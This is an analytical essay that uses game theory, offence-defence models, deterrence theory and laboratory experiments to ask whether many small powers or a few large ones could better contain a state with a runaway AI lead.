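Suppose that each member of a supply ban independently keeps its promise with probability 0.9, and that a single violation ruins the ban. The ban then holds with probability 0.9ⁿ for n members, which is 0.81 for two members and 0.35 for ten. For ten members to do as well as two, each would have to keep its promise with probability of about 0.98.

Hirshleifer's result gives some reason to expect members to be more reliable when everything depends on each of them, which he thought could explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. But a supply ban differs from a sea wall that several villages maintain, where a village that neglects its stretch floods itself too. A state that breaks a ban profits from the sale and shares the harm with everyone else. It can also charge more when the other suppliers keep their promises, since the leader cannot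 buy elsewhere.

For a ban, the number of suppliers matters more than the number of great powers. If only two of ten powers make advanced chips, the other eight can break the ban only by reselling chips or helping smugglers. The ban may still slow the leader considerably even if one supplier provides a tenth of the chips the leader wants. In that case, each member's restraint adds to the total effect, so the summation rule describes the ban better than the weakest-link rule.

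### When efforts add up

To outmatch a leader with a strength of 60, two powers with a strength of 50 each must both join a coalition. With ten powers of strength 10, only seven need to join. If each power joins independently with probability 0.9, the coalition is strong enough with probability 0.81 for the two large powers and 0.99 for the ten small ones. If each joins with probability 0.5, those probabilities fall to 0.25 and 0.17. The two groups are equally likely to succeed when each power's probability of joining is a little under 0.6, and the small powers do better above that point.

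The advantage of having spare members also disappears as the leader grows. The table again assumes that each power joins with probability 0.9.

| Leader's strength | Needed out of two powers of 50 | Chance of a strong enough coalition | Needed out of ten powers of 10 | Chance of a strong enough coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.99 | 5 | more than 0.99 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.81 | 7 | 0.99 |
| 85 | 2 | 0.81 | 9 | 0.74 |
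| 95 | 2 | 0.81 | 10 | 0.35 |

When the leader reaches 95, any one of the ten small powers can make the coalition fail by staying out, just as any member can break a supply ban. The ten can therefore be a better check than two large powers early in the leader's rise and a much worse one later.

A state can also join an alliance but contribute less than its share. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained why small allies tend to do this. An ally pays the full cost of any defence it adds but receives only part of the benefit. It therefore stops adding defence when another unit would cost it more than it would gain, even if that unit would be well worth the cost to the alliance as a whole.

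They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis wants more defence because it has more to protect. Once Big Atlantis has bought what it wants, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it buys nothing. In practice the difference is less extreme, because free protection leaves the small ally richer and it may spend some of the savings on defence. But the larger ally's share of the cost is still greater than its share of the benefits.

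Dividing the same strength among more states makes the shortfall worse. Suppose each additional unit of defence costs 1 and is worth a state's strength divided by the number of units the alliance already has. A single power with a strength of 100 buys 100 units. Two powers of 50 stop buying at a combined total of 50 units, and ten powers of 10 stop at a combined total of 10. The best total for the group would be 100 in every case. If one power of 50 allies with five powers of 10, the large one pays for all 50 units they end up with.

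Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 14 members of NATO. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, or 0.635 using figures for 1960. Portugal was an exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7 percent, and it was using troops to suppress an independence movement in Angola.

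Fourteen members of one alliance are a small sample, and the United States had other reasons to arm heavily. But the pattern reversed for shared pipelines and depots, whose cost the members divided by agreed percentages. The larger members spent a smaller share of their income on these facilities, with a correlation of −0.54. This supports the view that how allies divide costs affects how much they contribute, though the smaller members also gained more directly from the facilities, many of which were on their land.

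Small powers could therefore reduce the problem by agreeing that each will pay a fixed share of every additional expense. Olson and Zeckhauser also suggested that NATO's smaller members could form a union, which would have more reason to contribute than each member had alone. Middle powers could similarly pool their computing budgets for AI, though this would make them more like a single large power. Mistrust can also help, because states that fear their allies arm more heavily, and those forces may be useful against the common enemy. South Korea or France might build its own AI for prestige or independence and still add to what a coalition could use.

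Olson and Zeckhauser made an exception for all-out war and extreme insecurity, when allies have little tendency to leave the burden to the largest, although together they still provide less defence than would be best for the group. Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew, because a country fighting for survival wants all the defence it can get. A runaway AI lead may create this urgency too late. While the leader is still weak enough to stop, governments may see its AI as an ordinary commercial advantage and leave containing it to others.

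### The time that agreement takes

Suppose the other states together start four times as strong as the leader and double their combined strength every 24 months, while the leader doubles its strength every 6 months. After t months, they are 4 × 2^(−t/8) times as strong as the leader. They are 2.4 times as strong after 6 months and 1.4 times after 12. The leader overtakes them after 16 months, and after 24 they are half as strong as the leader.

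Making the others eight times as strong at the start would delay the leader by only another 8 months. Slowing the leader so that its strength doubled every 12 months would give them 48 months instead of 16. New allies are therefore most useful if they bring a way to slow the leader, such as control over something it needs. These figures assume steady exponential growth. If the leader's AI kept shortening the doubling time, the others would have less time.

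The number of governments affects how much of this time they use. Suppose, for illustration, that each government decides independently and takes four months on average, with decision times following an exponential distribution, so that many decide quickly and a few take very long. If one government is enough, the average wait is two months with two governments and less than two weeks with ten. If all must agree, the average wait is six months with two and almost twelve with ten. If any seven of the ten are enough, it is 4.4 months, less than when two governments must both agree. If each decision takes eight months on average instead of four, unanimous agreement takes an average of 12 months with two governments and 23 with ten, by which time the leader has overtaken them.

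Large groups are therefore slow mainly when they wait for their slowest member. Ten powers could avoid much of the delay by letting those that are ready act first, if those powers are strong enough to succeed without the rest.

Governments may also delay on purpose to see what others do. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) studied groups that need a minimum number of participants, where only the members themselves know how much they would lose by taking part. Members have reason to wait and see who else commits, and the process can stop before enough have joined. Large groups succeed either immediately or never. This would make it important for a coalition against a leading state to have many commitments in place before the danger appears.

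Wars also take time to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites a count of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. In the example above, a coalition that began a war of that length on the first day would finish it about a month before the leader caught up, unless the fighting slowed the leader down. If the coalition spent a year negotiating first, it would still be fighting when its advantage disappeared.

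### Fighting opponents one at a time

The 16-month calculation also assumes that the others fight together. If the leader can attack them separately, it may not need to match their combined strength. *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory* (Taylor, 1985) describes a mathematical account of why concentrating forces matters, published in 1914 by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester. Lanchester assumed that modern weapons let every soldier fire at any enemy soldier. A larger army then inflicts more losses and spreads its own losses over more soldiers.

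For two equally skilled armies of sizes A and B, each loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the other's size:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

In these equations, A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle, so an army's fighting strength grows with the square of its size. Two armies of 500 are evenly matched, but Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) points out that an army of 500 beats two armies of 250 if it meets them separately. About 433 of its soldiers, or √(500² − 250²), remain after the first battle and about 354 after the second.

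The same calculation works for any number of equal forces. If n states divide a total strength of S equally, each has S/n. Beating all of them in turn reduces the square of the leader's strength by n × (S/n)², or S²/n, so they do as much damage as a single force of S/√n. A total strength of 100 is therefore worth 71 if two powers fight separately and only 32 if ten do.

In the growth race, a united coalition has 16 months before the leader overtakes it. If the leader can fight its opponents one at a time, it can beat two equal powers after 12 months and ten after less than three.

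This is a worst case, because it assumes that the other powers stand aside while the leader defeats each victim and that the leader needs no time to recover or occupy territory between battles. If soldiers can fight only one opponent at a time, as Lanchester thought was true of ancient battles, strength grows in proportion to numbers and the penalty for fighting separately disappears. Real battles often do not follow the square law. Data from the Battle of Britain and the Korean War, for example, do not show the advantage it predicts from massing aircraft.

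The law is harder still to apply to AI. A cyberattack that exploits a flaw in widely used software could hit ten countries as easily as one, so the leader might not need to fight them in turn. Nuclear weapons can also let a small state do unacceptable damage before it loses, and that damage matters more than how many soldiers the leader has left. The law is most relevant to a long conventional war or a contest in which each side wears down the other's drones and computing centres.

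### Why a fast rise can lead to war

War is costly, so both sides should usually prefer a deal in which the leader shares the benefits of AI generously and its rivals leave it alone. But Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* notes that both states may want such a deal and still know that the rising state's promise would be worthless once it became dominant.

Powell modeled this with two states that divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and a war in the next period with probability p + Δ. War destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, and the winner takes the rest.

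If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) in each period. If it waits, the rising state might give it the entire benefit today. From the next period on, however, the rising state will accept no less than it could get by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d), so the declining state gets at most what remains. If both care enough about the future, one period's generosity makes little difference, and the declining state prefers war when

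Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of all future benefits, the condition holds only when Δ is greater than 0.25. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 before the two can bargain again, its rival does better by attacking. If the same increase happens in ten steps of 0.04, the condition never holds, because the rising state can adjust its offer at each step. The speed of the change therefore matters as well as its size, and rapid AI progress could leave diplomats too little time to adjust.

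Preventive war is less attractive the more it would destroy. Because a probability cannot rise by more than 1, the condition for preventive war cannot hold if the war would destroy half or more of the benefits. If nuclear war is likely, it could therefore discourage an attack even on a state whose power is rising very fast. But even a small expected shift in power could justify sabotage that is decisive and destroys little.

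Powell's model has only one declining state. Several declining states would also face the volunteer's dilemma, because a state that attacks bears most of the burden while all the others benefit. A single large rival lacks this reason to wait, but it creates a different commitment problem because it may become the next dominant power if it defeats the leader. Smaller states may hesitate to help unless the rival can credibly promise not to take over the leader's AI and use it against them. That promise would be easier to believe from a coalition of small powers in which none could dominate the rest.

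Powell also argues that states may attack even without a sudden shift in power, because they expect deterring a rival indefinitely to cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Against a leading state whose strength keeps growing, the cost of deterrence would probably rise every year, and small powers might become unable to afford it sooner than a large one would, unless they shared the expense.

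Preventive war is not inevitable even when power could shift quickly. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of his work with Alexandre Debs, argues that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rivals could see the investment clearly, they would attack to stop it, so a state that expects an attack does not invest. Preventive war happens only when rivals are uncertain about what the state is doing.

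A state can also choose not to invest in a large AI training programme, but much of the progress is hidden inside companies. More observers could help detect it. If each of ten powers has an independent 10 percent chance of discovering a secret programme, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. Two powers would each need a 41 percent chance to do as well, which they might have if their intelligence services are much better. A small power that discovers the programme must still be able to stop it or persuade a stronger state that the evidence is real.

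## How the balance of attack and defence changes the answer

A small power that discovers a secret AI programme still has to act against it and survive the leading state's reaction. The offence-defence balance affects how hard both are. If defence is easier than attack, ten small states can each hold out alone, so dividing strength among them does little harm. But the leading state can defeat them one by one if attack is easier.

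### How scholars measure the balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its modern form in 1978 while writing about the security dilemma, in which the weapons a state buys for its own protection frighten its neighbours into arming too. He argued that the dilemma is severe when attack has the advantage and mild when defence does. He asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attack, and whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

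Jervis argued that when defence is strong, small states can hold off large ones or inflict losses that outweigh the gains of conquest, so size matters less. When attack is strong, he argued, wars end quickly and there is no time to find allies after the fighting starts. In 1870, Napoleon III wrongly expected to have plenty of time to win over Austria. States that remember such cases form alliances in peacetime, and Jervis thought this would push the world towards two camps. An advantage in attack might therefore lead many powers to form a few blocs, if they see the danger early enough.

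In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance of attack and defence as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 billion and the attacker needs $3 billion, the ratio is 3. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes this definition and builds on it.

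The number of powers matters only at some values of this ratio. Suppose again that a leading state has a strength of 60 and faces either two powers of 50 or ten powers of 10, each of which has to defend itself alone. At a ratio above 6, all the powers are safe, and below 1.2, none are. Between 1.2 and 6, only the large powers can hold out. If the leader doubles its strength, this range becomes 2.4 to 12, so a ratio of 8, which used to protect all the powers, now protects only the large ones.

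Nobody can measure the ratio this precisely in advance. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, many analysts thought that $20,000 missiles that could destroy $500,000 tanks had made defence dominant again. Jervis noted that a closer look at the war cast doubt on this, but he declined to judge. Governments have also badly misjudged the balance, as in 1914 and the 1930s, the two cases behind Christensen and Snyder's theory.

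Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, objected more broadly that technology only occasionally favours attack or defence, and that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether they go to war. He based this on a study of railways, modern artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. *War and the Engineers*, Damon Coletta's Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Lieber's later book, says Lieber found that defenders could use railways and tanks as well as attackers could. Coletta objects that Lieber separates equipment from the way armies organise and train to use it. The German army, for example, spent years experimenting before its tanks defeated France in 1940. Two states with equally good AI might likewise get very different results from it.

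Other evidence on war is divided. Stephen Van Evera thought the historical record clearly confirmed that easy attack leads to war. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) checked the claim against three and a half centuries of European wars and called the support for it "decidedly mixed".

Most of this dispute is about whether wars start, so it is a weaker objection to using the balance here. Containment also depends on who wins, and how hard it really is to attack affects that whatever leaders believe. Conditions that reduce the total harm from arming and war can also make containment harder. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that a moderate advantage for attack is the worst case, because the states pay for large armies and still fight big wars. When attack is very easy, wars are more likely but shorter and cheaper.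 That may be better for the people living through them, but a war may also be short because the leading state won, in which case containment failed.

### Attacking the others and disrupting the leader

Containment involves at least two balances between attack and defence, although writers usually speak of a single one for a whole era. The first is how easily the leading state can attack the others, and the second is how easily the others can disrupt its AI programme.

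The balance of attack and defence can differ between the leader and the other states because they have different targets to protect. The other states must protect whole societies, including their power grids, hospitals, armed forces and ministries. The leader also has a society to protect, but its AI programme depends on a limited number of data centres, suppliers and researchers. These are valuable and hard to hide, but the leader can concentrate its defences around them.

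| | Others can easily disrupt the leader's AI | Others cannot easily disrupt the leader's AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cannot easily attack the others** | Many powers: each can survive reprisals, and any of them might stop the programme | Many powers can hold out for now, but a few large ones do better if the lead keeps growing |
| **Leader can easily attack the others** | Many powers if one blow ends the danger, a few if the leader can recover and retaliate | A few large powers: the leader can defeat small ones separately |

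If states can defend themselves easily and the leader's programme is fragile, dividing power among many small states does little harm. With more states, it is more likely that at least one will act against the programme, and a state that acts doesn't have to fear being conquered for it. The main drawback is the higher risk that one of them attacks a harmless programme by mistake.

If neither side can do much harm to the other, small states keep their independence, but they have to keep improving their defences because the leader's AI keeps improving. A large power can fund its own research to keep up, while ten small ones would have to pool theirs.

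Peace is most at risk when the leader and its rivals can all attack each other easily, because each side gains by moving first. The leader would have to disarm every capable state at once, which is harder with ten than with two. But if a small state expects retaliation and its sabotage might delay the programme by only a few months, it may decide, like a player in Diekmann's game, that it would lose more by acting than it would gain.

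When the leader can attack with few resources and its own AI programme is well protected, small states have little hope unless they fight together. A large power might still survive, but it may not if the leader is far enough ahead.

A runaway lead would probably push the world towards this last situation, since better AI helps the leader both to attack and to guard its own research. This makes many powers a weaker check as the leader rises, as does the shrinking number of spare coalition members. Small states could respond by forming a bloc.

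### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that most definitions treat the ratio of attack to defence spending needed for a successful attack as fixed, so if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million should overcome $2 million. They argue that this is often wrong. A wall along half of a border is nearly useless because attackers can go round it, but a wall along the whole border may stop them completely. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defence might have done much better.

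Garfinkel and Dafoe made a simple model of an invasion. A front has N points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which it will choose, so it spreads its force D evenly and has D/N at each point. The attacker concentrates at a few points, up to a maximum useful force M at each. Defenders have the advantage of cover, so the attacker needs B times as many troops as the defender to break through. At a point where the attacker has massed its maximum, the force that gets through is

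M − B × D/N

or nothing, if that number is negative. In their example there are 10 points, the attacker needs twice the defender's numbers, and forces are counted in units of M. Two equal armies then produce these results:

| Size of each army | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

As forces on both sides grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more gaps in the defence, but the defender benefits once it can cover them all. The Normandy landings fit this model fairly well. The Allies spread false information about where they would land, so German forces had to cover many possible sites, and even then the landings were costly. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany might have been able to defend every plausible beach.

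In this model, splitting the defender into several states makes no difference if they hold the same front with the same total force, but it does if each state has to guard its entire border. If a square country splits into nine equal squares, they have three times as much border to guard between them. An army of 5 that could stop an equal attacker on a front of 10 points would then be spread over 30, and about two thirds of the attacking force would get through.

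The model for software is closer to AI. Suppose a system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D each uncover flaws at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. The expected number of usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all, is

A × (N − D)/N

If a system has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard, the attacker ends up with 9 flaws that the defender missed when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, and 9 again when each finds 90. AI makes searching easier for everyone, so it could first make computers less secure and later make them more secure than ever.

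The same formula can compare a few large powers with many small ones. Suppose everyone uses the same software with 100 flaws, the leading state finds 60 of them, and the other states together have enough capacity to find 80.

| The other states | Usable flaws if each works alone | If they share what they find | If they also divide up the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two equal powers | 36 | 22 | 12 |
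| Ten equal powers | 55 | 26 | 12 |

Working alone, the ten small powers are almost defenceless. Sharing their discoveries removes most of the disadvantage, and dividing up the work removes all of it. This is among the easiest kinds of cooperation, because copying a repair to common software takes almost no effort. But governments have a motive to withhold the flaws they find, because they can use them if they keep them secret.

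If the others had found 80 of 100 flaws, even an infinitely capable leader could use only the remaining 20, though one may be enough. The model also assumes that every flaw found is fixed at once and that programmers add no new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would clearly win only if defenders found most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

### Cyber operations

Attack may have less of an advantage in cyberspace than most people long assumed. They reasoned that a defender has to protect a whole network while an intruder needs only one way in, and one early estimate put the cost ratio at 132 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Huntley and Shives (2025), in a review of the debate, cite Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's reply that people mistake ease of deception for ease of attack. Getting into a network unnoticed may be easy, but doing lasting damage at a chosen moment takes much more preparation.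 A leading state could therefore read almost everything its rivals write and still be unable to make them obey.

AI makes it easier to prepare for attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to get ready for AI-enabled attacks, according to an Axios report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. But they also wrote that AI already helps defenders repair weaknesses "that have accumulated for years", and called this opportunity a "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

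Some signatories sell the AI in question, but their account agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The danger is greatest while attackers have powerful tools and defenders haven't yet worked through the backlog. Small states may take longest to do this because they have fewer specialists and may depend on foreign companies for the best models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

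The other variable in Jervis's theory was whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and that is also hard with AI. A model that can find flaws in a state's own software can find them in everyone else's. If the leading state said it was using its best AI only to repair its own networks, other states could not easily check.

Encryption has so far been the main exception to the rule that attacking is easy in cyberspace. A good cipher costs almost nothing to use and protects a poor country's messages as well as a superpower's. AI could change this. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using one of its models had seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.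 Neither result affected systems in use.

Anthropic published these findings, but a company that found a more serious weakness might tell only its own government. Secrecy would protect the public from criminals, but it could leave the leading state's government aware of weaknesses unknown to other governments. That advantage might be brief, since researchers elsewhere could find the same weaknesses. Even a brief advantage could matter, because replacing a broken cipher doesn't protect messages that a rival has already recorded.

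Codebreaking would hurt a large coalition more than a single rival. Suppose the leader has an independent 10 percent chance of reading each member's messages, and reading any one member's messages reveals the plan. The chance that the plan leaks is 19 percent with two members and 65 percent with ten. The leader would also learn which members were having doubts.

Allies might not agree on whether their codes were broken. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers the keys. A result that only makes an attack faster is much harder to check and may need human experts. A small state with few cryptographers would have to decide whether to believe a larger ally's warning or the leader's reassurance.

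### Drones

Cheap drones seem to favour weaker states, because a state that cannot afford a modern air force can still buy thousands of them. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones it had smuggled into Russia, a much stronger power, to damage long-range bombers at bases far from the front. The bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces.

The outcome is less clear when both sides have enormous numbers of drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms to help the attacker at first, by overwhelming a target's defences, but defending drones might eventually fill the airspace around the target. Drones can hover and coordinate, and one might deal with several attackers in turn, so full coverage is more plausible than with missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and their argument dates from 2019, when armed swarms were still speculative.

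Cheap drones would make both the leader's data centres and other states' cities easier to attack, so in the early period they favour attack on both sides. After that, the outcome would depend on who could build the most. A leading state whose AI also ran its factories might outproduce everyone else, and drones would then help the leader rather than the small states they had helped before. States that expect this have a reason to build up stocks early and to share designs and production lines, since each drone would probably cost more to make in ten small factories than in one large one.

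### Missile defence

In missile defence, the weak state is the one that relies on attack, because it can deter the leader only if some of its missiles would get through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model. The attacker fires A missiles, the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them, and each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target. If every missile that gets past the interceptors hits, the expected number of hits is

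A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose the leading state has 200 interceptors and each works 70 percent of the time. If a rival fires 100 missiles, each missile faces two interceptors, and about 9 get through. If a rival has only 50 missiles, each faces four interceptors, and the expected number that get through falls to 0.4. If a rival has 10, each faces twenty interceptors, and it can expect practically none to get through.

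If two powers split an arsenal equally, each can therefore do far less than half the damage. Two powers with 50 missiles each would have to fire together to do as much damage as one power with 100, and ten powers with 10 each would all have to fire together. If they did not act together, the leader could threaten them one at a time.

The formula overstates the defender's chances by treating each interceptor's success as independent. If a decoy fools one interceptor, it may fool the other nineteen. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of the roughly 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024, but when Iran fired almost 200 ballistic missiles that October, at least two dozen got through. That is a respectable result against conventional warheads, but it would be catastrophic if the warheads were nuclear.

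Growth on both sides also favours the state firing the missiles. If the rival has 200 missiles and the leader 400 interceptors, 18 missiles get through instead of 9. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could avoid this by building a complete wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. A large rival can therefore respond to a leader's missile defences by building more missiles, but small states may not have the budget to do so.

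### Whether small nuclear arsenals would survive

A state's weapons have to survive a first attack before missile defences matter. States usually hide them in submarines or on mobile launchers that are difficult to track. Their survival against a state with far better AI would depend on whether it could find them.

Suppose the state with runaway AI finds and destroys each launcher with the same probability, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that it destroys another state's entire force.

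| Chance of destroying each launcher | A state with 100 launchers | A state with 50 | A state with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher, a state with 100 launchers can expect to have ten left, enough to threaten the attacker with terrible retaliation. A state with ten launchers can expect to have one left, and there is a 35 percent chance that it has none. Missile defence makes the smaller state's position worse, because the attacker can aim all its interceptors at the few missiles that remain.

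Pessimists about small arsenals think such probabilities are achievable. Hunting for launchers means comparing huge quantities of satellite images, radar returns and sonar recordings, which AI is good at. Some forces are also very small. Britain and France each have four missile submarines and normally keep at least one at sea, so Britain's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack may depend on a single boat staying hidden. Lieber and Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, doubt more generally that nuclear weapons ended the struggle for military advantage. Nuclear-armed states have kept competing, which would be strange if they were sure their deterrents were safe.

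Optimists can point out that a 65 percent chance of losing at least one city is still a powerful deterrent. The leader would need to be nearly certain of success, and it could not test the attack beforehand. Jervis argued that a state can protect its second strike for much less than it costs a rival to threaten it, and this may still be true. A state can add decoys and move its launchers more often. Its own AI, even if a year or two behind, could help it hide them from the leader's sensors. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft with complete command of the sky hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill, although sensors have improved greatly since.

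The need to build hardware would also slow the leader down. Better software can arrive within days, but the leader would still have to build and launch satellites, lay underwater sensors and manufacture interceptors. A leader whose AI doubles in strength every six months will not double its number of sensors as quickly unless its factories speed up too. Nuclear deterrence may therefore outlast most other defences against a runaway lead. However, governments keep what they know about finding submarines secret, so outsiders cannot say how much warning there would be.

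Small arsenals would probably survive the early part of a leader's rise, but they would be the first to fail if it continued. Instead of finding the weapons, the leader could try to interfere with the communications that carry the order to fire them. A state that fears this can let its commanders fire without an order, or plan to launch as soon as its radars show an attack. Both measures make the deterrent harder to disable but accidental war more likely, and nine frightened nuclear states would have more chances for such an accident than two.

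Many separate arsenals have an advantage if their owners hide them in different ways. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would not reveal missile trucks in a forest or missiles in tunnels, so the leader might need several breakthroughs to disarm everyone. But a single large rival could also use all of these methods, and the Soviet Union used most of them.

If the leader has to attack all the small states at once, ten forces of 10 launchers are as hard to eliminate as one force of 100. But the leader can attack one small state and leave the others alone. To prevent that, each small state would have to promise to retaliate for an attack on any of the others. The leader may not believe that a state whose cities are intact would sacrifice them for a neighbour that has already lost its weapons.

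## Laboratory experiments, computer simulations and war games

Small nuclear states that rely on one another to retaliate are in a volunteer's dilemma, and Diekmann's formula predicts that larger groups more often end with nobody acting. Experimenters have tested this by having people play the game in groups of different sizes.

### Volunteers in small and large groups

In *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, Franzen (1995) told 203 people how many others were in their group, from 1 to 100, and let each choose once whether to volunteer, which meant giving up 50 points so that every member would receive 100. Volunteering was less common in larger groups, though the decline was uneven. In Oshima's *繰り返しボランティア・ジレンマ・ゲームの実験的検討*, a Japanese study of the repeated game, 43 percent volunteered in groups of five and 35 percent in groups of nine. At those rates, a group of five would have at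 least one volunteer 94 percent of the time and a group of nine 98 percent. The formula predicts 58 and 54 percent for these chances.

These success rates are calculated rather than observed. Franzen had only about 25 people for each group size and assigned them to groups afterwards, so there were hardly any large groups.

In a later experiment, reported in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Everyone received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the formula predicts, but larger groups less often had no volunteer, contrary to the formula. The table compares the formula's predictions with the volunteering rates that *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* estimated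 by fitting a model to the same data. The last column is calculated from those estimates.

| Group size | Each person volunteers, formula | Each person volunteers, fitted | Nobody volunteers, formula | Nobody volunteers, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

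Goeree and Holt (2005) had already suggested why in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*. People usually choose the option that pays better, but they sometimes make mistakes or act on other motives such as generosity, especially when the difference in pay is small. This randomness pulls everyone's rate of volunteering towards one half. That is lower than the formula assumes for a pair but higher than it assumes for a group of twelve, so the larger group is more likely than predicted to produce the one volunteer it needs.

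The same randomness is more dangerous among states than in a laboratory, where an unnecessary volunteer loses only a little money, because a state that sabotages the leader by mistake could start a war. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once, with each person receiving €10 if at least one member of their group volunteered. In the two groups of about 100, roughly 22 people volunteered when it cost €5 and 17 when it cost €8.

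Kopányi-Peuker's small groups did much worse. Among groups of three, 67 percent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher. All 16 groups of 15 or more had a volunteer. Some of this was luck, since only 11 percent of people in the groups of 15 volunteered at the higher cost, and at that rate about one such group in six would have no volunteer. But under the formula, a group of about 100 has only a 20 percent chance of having a volunteer at the higher cost, which is hard to reconcile with the 17 volunteers.

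Oshima's experiment let people learn from one another by showing them after each round how many had volunteered. It had 144 students play 15 rounds in groups of 4 to 10. Groups of five had a volunteer in 78 percent of rounds and groups of nine in 94 percent. Most students played in both a small and a large group, and far more of them never volunteered in groups of nine or ten than in the small groups. Volunteering also became rarer in later rounds, yet the share of rounds with no volunteer stayed at 16 or 17 percent. Oshima suggests that people felt safe holding back once they had seen that others would act.

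The prediction that larger groups fail more often has therefore done badly in the laboratory. That removes one theoretical objection to many small powers, but it does not show that they would do better than a few large ones. In these games any volunteer is certain to succeed, however large the group, so adding people adds capacity. Suppose instead that two powers each volunteer at the rate fitted for pairs, and that a volunteer always succeeds. Compare them with twelve powers, each a sixth of the size, that volunteer at the rate fitted for groups of twelve, and suppose that a volunteer among them succeeds only a sixth of the time. The two powers stop the leader with probability 0.89, and the twelve with probability 0.33.

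Larger groups also cooperated less in another of Franzen's games, the assurance game, in which a player benefits from cooperating only if the others cooperate too. This game is closer to a coalition that needs most of its members, and for such a coalition the laboratory evidence points towards fewer powers.

### What allies do after winning

Allies who defeat a leading state may have to decide who gets its chips, laboratories and territory. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) studied this with a game in which allies spend money to beat an outside opponent. The winning allies share the prize equally in one version and compete for it in the other.

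*Brothers in Arms* found that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did, and that people expected this. Alliances whose members would later fight each other put less effort into the joint fight than alliances whose members would share the winnings peacefully.

A standard model of contests shows how large this effect could be for purely selfish players. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and the prize is worth 100. If two former allies fight over it, each spends 25 and nets 25 on average, compared with 50 each if they share. Because they expect less, they contribute less to the joint effort, and their chance of beating a single opponent who would keep the whole prize falls from one in three to one in five. With ten allies, the chance is one in 11 if they expect to share the prize and about one in 100 if they expect to fight over it.

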